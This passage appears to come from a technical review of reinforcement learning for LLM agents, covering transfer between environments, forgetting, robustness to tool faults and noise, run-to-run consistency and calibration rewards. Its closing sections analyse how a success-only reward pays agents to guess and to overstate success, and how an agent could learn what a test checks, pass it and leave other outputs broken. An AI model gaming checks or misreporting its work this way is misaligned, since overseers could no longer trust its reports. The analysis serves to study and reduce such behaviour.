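| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
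| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the environment where the agent trained and by 3.4 points in other environments. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in others.

Transfer was strongest where the environments required similar skills. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the untrained agent pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained agent searched for the important details. But the same training lowered the ALFWorld score by almost ten points.

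Training on BabyAI cut the agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the same training raised their smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, which casts doubt on this explanation. It also lowered that model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Training in one environment can evidently help or harm performance in others in ways that are hard to predict.

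The researchers also had GPT-5-mini classify the agents' failures. On WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures when the agent had trained there, but 21.9% when it had trained elsewhere. In every environment, more than 10% of failures came from agents that stopped checking once they were confident in an answer, like the agent that verified X and forgot y.

Gains from training carry over better to a new environment if it works much like the old one. Zhou and colleagues moved MEM1 from its stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search without further training. MEM1 answered 39.7% of questions correctly, compared with 33.4% for an untrained model of the same size.

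Training on many environments can still produce only a small gain in new ones. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 1,516 of their simulated business tasks and tested it on AutomationBench, which uses none of the same applications. The pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by update 40 and then stayed in that range. The training reward kept rising, so the agent was still improving on its training tasks with no further visible benefit on AutomationBench.

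Even the early gain is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues made 18 pairwise comparisons between evaluations of the trained and untrained models, and only one was significant at the 5% level. Their main result, 40.3%, comes from one checkpoint within the range.

SFT produced much larger gains in the same project. It raised Qwen3.6-27B from 16.0% to 32.0% and Qwen3.5-27B from 3.2% to 23.2%. But these weaker models imitated successful attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, which already scored 37.6%, so they had much more room to improve. The experiment therefore does not show that SFT transfers better than reinforcement learning.

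The choice of training environments matters. SFT on 2,229 trajectories from Jiang and colleagues' environments raised Qwen3.6-27B to 29.5%. With the same number of trajectories from each of four other public collections, the model reached between 15.8% and 21.5%, and the weakest collection brought no improvement.

### Learning one environment after another

If skills transfer poorly, developers can train an agent in every environment it will need. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one of their environments and then in a second, testing all 20 ordered pairs. After the second stage, the score in the first environment had fallen by an average of only 2.0 points. The largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

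However, training on a first environment rarely improved results on the second. Two-stage training scored lower than training on the second environment alone in 15 of the 20 cases, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20, although Xi and colleagues write that it matches or exceeds single-environment training. One exception was TextCraft, where the score was 86.0 with BabyAI training first and 80.9 without it.

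Training order also affected performance in environments the agent had never seen. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0. Adding training on BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

The researchers then trained agents in all five environments in sequence and compared them with an agent trained on a random mixture. The final results were similar, although agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. A mixture avoids having to choose an order, but it requires all the environments to be available from the start.

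### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) directly compares forgetting under the two methods and reports that reinforcement learning consistently preserved more of a model's earlier abilities, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The training algorithm affected forgetting only by changing that divergence.

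Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning samples outputs the model is already likely to produce and shifts probability towards the ones that receive more reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifts the model towards outside examples, which may be very unlike anything it would have written.

Suppose, for example, that an agent passes a task 25% of the time. The closest policy that always passes drops the failed attempts and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions. Each successful attempt becomes four times as likely, so the divergence from the original policy is log 4, or about 1.4. If SFT instead teaches the agent to reproduce a single expert trajectory that it would originally have written once in a billion attempts, the resulting policy also always passes, but its divergence is log 10⁹, or about 20.7.

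This explanation implies that SFT should also cause less forgetting if its examples resemble the model's own outputs. Hou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they measured transfer to other subjects, not forgetting. Staying close to the original model isn't enough by itself, though. When Lin and colleagues penalized drift from it during SFT, the models followed changed instructions better than after plain SFT on answers, but not as well as after training with varied prompts.

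The evidence for agents is weaker. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting, but they had no SFT runs to compare with, so the result can't be credited to reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues tested models on BFCL-v4, which includes requests that none of the available functions can fulfil. The two models trained with SFT became 5 and 8 points worse at declining such requests, probably because every training task had required the agent to change something. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the score (from 79.7% to 79.4%), but that run used a different model and changed its behaviour less overall.

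Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting in every case. Late in training, Liu and colleagues' smaller coding agent began to fail tasks it had already mastered.

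## Do the gains survive faults, noise and repetition?

Agents usually train on tasks where the tools respond, the customer knows what to ask for, and one success earns the reward. In use, a payment service may time out, a customer may contradict an earlier message, and the same request may come in every day. Xi and colleagues tested agents in unfamiliar environments. The experiments below keep the same kind of task but add faults or noise, or run the task again.

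### A higher score and a smaller drop

Suppose training raises an agent's pass rate from 40% to 60% when its tools work, and from 30% to 45% when some of them fail. The agent now completes more tasks despite faults, but faults lower its pass rate by 15 percentage points instead of 10. It keeps 75% of its fault-free pass rate both before and after training.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the share:

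fault robustness = min(pass rate with faults / pass rate without faults, 1)

The pass rate with faults is the most useful measure for someone who only wants the work done. The drop and the share help show whether the agent learned to handle faults in training or just got better at the tasks. Neither means much alone, because an agent that fails every task has no drop.

### Four versions of one model

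In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 requests that call for a tool in 22 ways. Some alterations put typos in the request or reworded a tool's description. Others added a second tool with the same name, or gave a wrong tool a tempting suffix such as "Fast". In the last six, the model's first call returned an error, such as a timeout or a rate limit, and the researchers scored what the model did next.

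Zhou and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. The first had no further training, the second had SFT, and the third had GRPO on clean tasks under a public recipe called ToolRL. For the fourth, they kept that recipe but replaced the clean tasks with altered ones that did not include tool errors. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and its last column is the score on unaltered tasks minus the drop.

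| Version | Unaltered tasks | All alterations | Drop from tool errors | Score after a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.608 ± 0.070 | 0.390 ± 0.016 | 0.237 ± 0.073 | 0.371 |
| SFT | 0.598 ± 0.068 | 0.267 ± 0.014 | 0.577 ± 0.068 | 0.021 |
| RL on clean tasks | 0.638 ± 0.065 | 0.404 ± 0.016 | 0.315 ± 0.071 | 0.323 |
| RL on altered tasks | 0.643 ± 0.065 | 0.463 ± 0.016 | 0.231 ± 0.071 | 0.412 |

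Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks did little for robustness. The trained model's average over all alterations is only 1.4 points above the untrained model's, and the intervals overlap. After a tool error, the trained model scored about 5 points lower than the untrained one, although it was slightly better on unaltered tasks. ToolRL had a similar effect on two other models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 57.3% to 70.4% on unaltered tasks but fell from 36.8% to 32.5% after a tool error. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 51.8% to 62.8% on unaltered tasks but fell from 34.4% to 33.2% after a tool error. The six kinds of error reuse the same 199 requests, so none of these declines is certain. Still, all three models did worse after a tool error, which is a reason not to treat a higher score on unaltered tasks as a sign of robustness.

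SFT did far worse, scoring 2% after an error. A score that low looks more like the result of a fixed habit than a lost ability. The model may have learned, for instance, to write a final answer after any tool output, much as Lin and colleagues' models learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never varied.

Training on altered tasks gave the best result in every column. In a request-by-request comparison, the model trained this way had a smaller drop than the model trained on clean tasks, and chance would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times. The researchers describe this as closing about 27% of the gap caused by tool errors, measured from the model trained on clean tasks. The drop was almost the same as the untrained model's (0.231 against 0.237), so much of the benefit is in avoiding the harm that training on clean tasks seems to do.

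The smaller drop is surprising because neither model met a tool error in training. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to more persistent retrying. The model trained on clean tasks failed 808 of the 1,194 tests with tool errors. In 380 of these it made no second call and often just wrote that the tool seemed to have failed. The model trained on altered tasks failed 702 and made no second call in only 240. It made wrong second calls in the other 462, compared with 428 for the first model, so about three quarters of the reduction in giving up turned into successes.

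However, the scoring favours persistence. A second call to the right tool earns full credit even after an authentication error, although a real service would probably return the same error again. The tests end after that second call, so they don't measure whether an agent would retry forever or lose track of a longer task. The training reward compares the model's tool call with a stored one, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewarding completed tasks.

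A larger model doesn't reliably help. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to tool errors, while Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. But Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20% into longer tasks and found that most of their 15 commercial models kept nearly all of their fault-free accuracy. Rewording the instructions hurt many of these models more than the faults did. The agents could usually retry more than once, and several of the models were far stronger than any in the table.

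### Recovering from mistakes

ToolRL trains on recorded inputs, so its models never see the consequences of their own calls. Agents that train by acting over many turns do, and they seem to learn something about recovery. Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO by placing both versions in identical situations and sampling 16 next actions from each. For FrozenLake, the grid puzzle, they computed the exact value of every move. For DeepCoder-MT, they scored each draft of a program by the share of tests it passed. They then repeated the comparison just after inserting a mistake.

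| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained agent acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations just after a mistake where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, untrained | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks completed after a mistake, trained | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained agent was clearly better at repairing bad steps but no better at ordinary ones. An outcome reward would encourage this, because it doesn't penalize mistakes that the agent fixes before it runs out of turns. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. This is a problem for an agent that sends payments or deletes records, because some of its mistakes can't be undone.

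The inserted mistakes were the agent's own wrong actions, and a broken tool may call for a different response. But *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found similar evidence in a more realistic setting. It compared 100 trajectories from an agent after SFT with 100 from the same agent after further reinforcement learning. After the further training, the agent more often solved a task despite a failed command, and more often reread what it had written to check it. Recovery was still the weakest ability examined, and the researchers suspect that it needs its own training data.

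### Putting the noise into training

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, make that data by disturbing the agent's simulated user and tools during training. In their method, NoisyAgent, the user may be vague, change its requirements or add irrelevant details. Tools may return an error, a truncated result, wrong information or a lot of padding. A second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes these disturbances, which leave the underlying task solvable.

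The noise arrives gradually. For each task the agent makes 64 attempts, all of them clean at first. Once some attempts are noisy, the software measures the gap

gap = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts

for each type of noise. If the gap is below 0.05, it makes that noise more severe and applies it to more attempts, up to half of them. An agent that succeeds in 40% of clean attempts and 36% of noisy ones is ready for worse. The rule has a weakness with hard tasks, because an agent that succeeds only 4% of the time can't have a gap above 0.04 and would move on even if noise defeated it completely.

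Chen and colleagues also compute advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose six of eight clean attempts succeed and two of eight noisy ones do. In a single pool, every success would get an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a noisy success gets +1.73 and a clean success only +0.58, so training gives more weight to what worked despite the noise. A noisy failure gets −0.58 instead of −1, which penalizes the agent less for failures the noise may have caused.

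The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four runs. Ordinary training uses GSPO, the algorithm NoisyAgent builds on. The six domains are retail, airline and telecom support, food delivery, in-store services and travel booking.

| | Retail, clean | Retail, noisy | Drop | Six domains, clean | Six domains, noisy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.3% | 24.1% | 11.2 | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
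| Ordinary training | 46.5% | 31.8% | 14.7 | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Noise in training | 47.6% | 36.4% | 11.2 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |

Ordinary training improved the agent's scores under noise by improving its performance overall. Noise lowered its scores by a larger amount after training in all six domains, but the share of its clean score that it kept did not change. Adding noise to the training raised that share and slightly raised the clean scores. Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern, keeping 75% of its clean score before training, 76% after ordinary training and 85% after training with noise.

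These gains may shrink with other kinds of noise. The test, AgentNoiseBench, comes from an overlapping group of researchers and uses the same two categories, user noise and tool noise. The training reward also comes from a model that checks rubrics, so it partly reflects that model's approval.

The essential part of training with noise seems to be keeping some attempts clean. On food delivery tasks, the full method scored 21.5% under noise, compared with 16.0% for ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues put noise into every attempt, the score fell to 13.3%, little better than the untrained model's 11.8%. Removing the gradual schedule lowered the score by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

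The trained agent also behaved differently from Zhou and colleagues' persistent model. On noisy retail tasks, it made fewer tool calls (11.4 per task, against 13.7 after ordinary training) and wrote about twice as much to the user. Retrying more is evidently only one way to cope, and when a customer is unclear, a careful reply may help more than another tool call.

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) tests the same idea on a model far larger than NoisyAgent's, with 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for each token. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, also took part in the NoisyAgent research, so this isn't an independent replication. VitaBench covers delivery, shops and travel, and τ²-Bench covers customer service.

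| | Before RL | RL without noise | RL with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Drop | 3.7 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| Drop | 20.0 | 24.9 | 21.1 |

On VitaBench, ordinary training almost tripled the score without noise, but the share of that score retained under noise fell from 63% to 47%. Training with noise raised that share to 70%. Under noise, the model trained with noise scored 20.5, compared with 13.3 for the model trained without it. The report gives no confidence intervals, but this difference is much harder to dismiss than the difference between the two models' scores without noise, which is too small to be meaningful.

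Faults during training can also lower an agent's success rate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to plan trips that meet a budget and other constraints. Each tool call during training had a fixed probability of failing, and when one failed, the agent received a message that the tool was unavailable. They trained versions at different failure rates, then tested them all with working tools. Failure rates up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training became slower and less stable, and the final success rate fell noticeably.

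The demonstrations for this task average about nine tool calls. At a failure rate of 10% per call, 61% of nine-call attempts would meet at least one failure, compared with 37% at a rate of 5%. Wu and colleagues think that at the 10% rate too few attempts succeed for the agent to learn from. This fits the NoisyAgent result, where noise in every training attempt lowered the score on delivery tasks from 21.3% to 14.8% even in tests without noise. Wu and colleagues tested only with working tools, so their experiment measures how much faults in training lower performance under those conditions, but not how much they improve robustness to faults.

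### Doing it again tomorrow

An agent can get different results from the same request even when no faults occur. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested three models 50 times on each of 200 customer-service tasks. GPT-5-mini passed some attempts and failed others on 123 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B on 111 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 94.

Better models aren't always steadier. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found only modest consistency in all 15 models, after two years of releases in which accuracy had risen much more. With p as the pass rate on one task, their measure of consistent outcomes is

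outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The consistency score equals 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 at a pass rate of 50%. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, while pass^4, the chance of four successes in a row, rises from 0.01% to 6%. Rabanser and colleagues note that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Smaller models may also score well partly because they fail some tasks every time. Pass^k is more useful to users because it is 0 for a task the agent always fails.

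In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents diagnosed the causes of software failures much more consistently with a stronger model. They attempted each case three times. With the weaker model, Luna, they solved 32–36% of cases on some attempts but not on others. With the stronger model, Sol, that share was 7–8%, although the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The two models differ in much more than one stage of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding success.

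Fewer studies compare models before and after training. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model answered each mathematics problem 16 times at several stages of reinforcement learning. Training mainly increased the number of problems it got right on all or nearly all attempts. This is encouraging, but each answer involved only about one tool call.

Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for agents with longer tasks. They report the average pass rate over four attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once. Dividing the first by the second gives the average pass rate on tasks the agent solved at least once. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B without noise:

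| | Untrained | Ordinary training | Noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59% | 62% | 62% |
| Airline | 52% | 59% | 59% |
| Telecom | 53% | 64% | 63% |

The figure rose after ordinary training in all six domains and for both model sizes. Part of the rise is automatic, because an agent with a higher pass rate also succeeds more often on the tasks it can solve. After training, the agent still failed more than a third of its attempts at tasks it had shown it could do. Training with noise made no further difference, so coping with disturbances and producing the same result repeatedly appear to be separate problems.

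*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends running both versions of the agent several times on each task and testing the differences task by task, because an average pass^k can hide tasks on which the agent got worse.

If an agent keeps changing its approach to the same task, that is an easy-to-check sign that its answers may be wrong. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 attempts by six models at 19 tasks. Where a model chose similar tools in a similar order each time, 90.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 61.2% where the sequence varied. Whether the arguments to the same tools varied made no significant difference. Easy tasks probably produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers, so forcing an agent to repeat its steps might not help.

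### Why a 0/1 reward pays for guessing

An unreliable agent would be easier to work with if it could tell which of its results to doubt. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else gives it no reason to learn that. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and declining to answer earns 0. So a guess pays whenever it has any chance at all. The agent also loses nothing by sounding certain. In the first attempt at the DeepChem bug, "the bug is fixed" and "I checked X but not y" would have earned the same reward.

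Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a second term to the reward. The model gives its answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. Averaging over right and wrong answers gives

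expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second part disappears when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

Some penalties for bad forecasts can make wrong answers more rewarding than honest attempts. The logarithmic score also favours accurate probabilities, but its penalty can grow without limit. If it were added to the reward for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, even with accurate confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn more, at 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem.

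They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
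|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with the 0/1 reward, apparently because accuracy rose while the model remained overconfident. The trained model's 63% accuracy and 0.37 error are what a model would get by giving every answer 100% confidence, and the other scores are consistent with this. By the same arithmetic, the untrained model's average confidence was about 93%. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose.

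The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions the error was 0.21, roughly half the untrained model's. Training a separate classifier to predict when the first model is right did nearly as well on HotpotQA (0.07) and slightly worse on unfamiliar questions (0.24), but it requires running two large models. The comparison is a little unfair to the 0/1 reward, because only the calibration reward gave the model practice at stating its confidence.

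The calibration reward doesn't teach a model to decline to answer. Its expected value is never below zero when the model's stated confidence is accurate, so a poor guess still earns reward on average if the model gives it low confidence. A developer could discourage guessing by subtracting a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, for example, answering would increase the expected reward only when p was above one half.

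Later methods keep the Brier term. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, have Qwen3-8B give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset where more than one diagnosis can be reasonable, its sets of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, against 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained on single answers. However, its first-listed diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%).

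All of these experiments reward finished answers, and none shows how the method would work over a 30-turn task. An agent would have to judge its chances from its own record, which may omit whatever decides the outcome. Its confidence would also be an estimate of its chance of passing the success check. If an agent learned that the DeepChem test checks only X and y, it could report 95% confidence, pass 95% of the time, and leave the other two arrays broken in every attempt.
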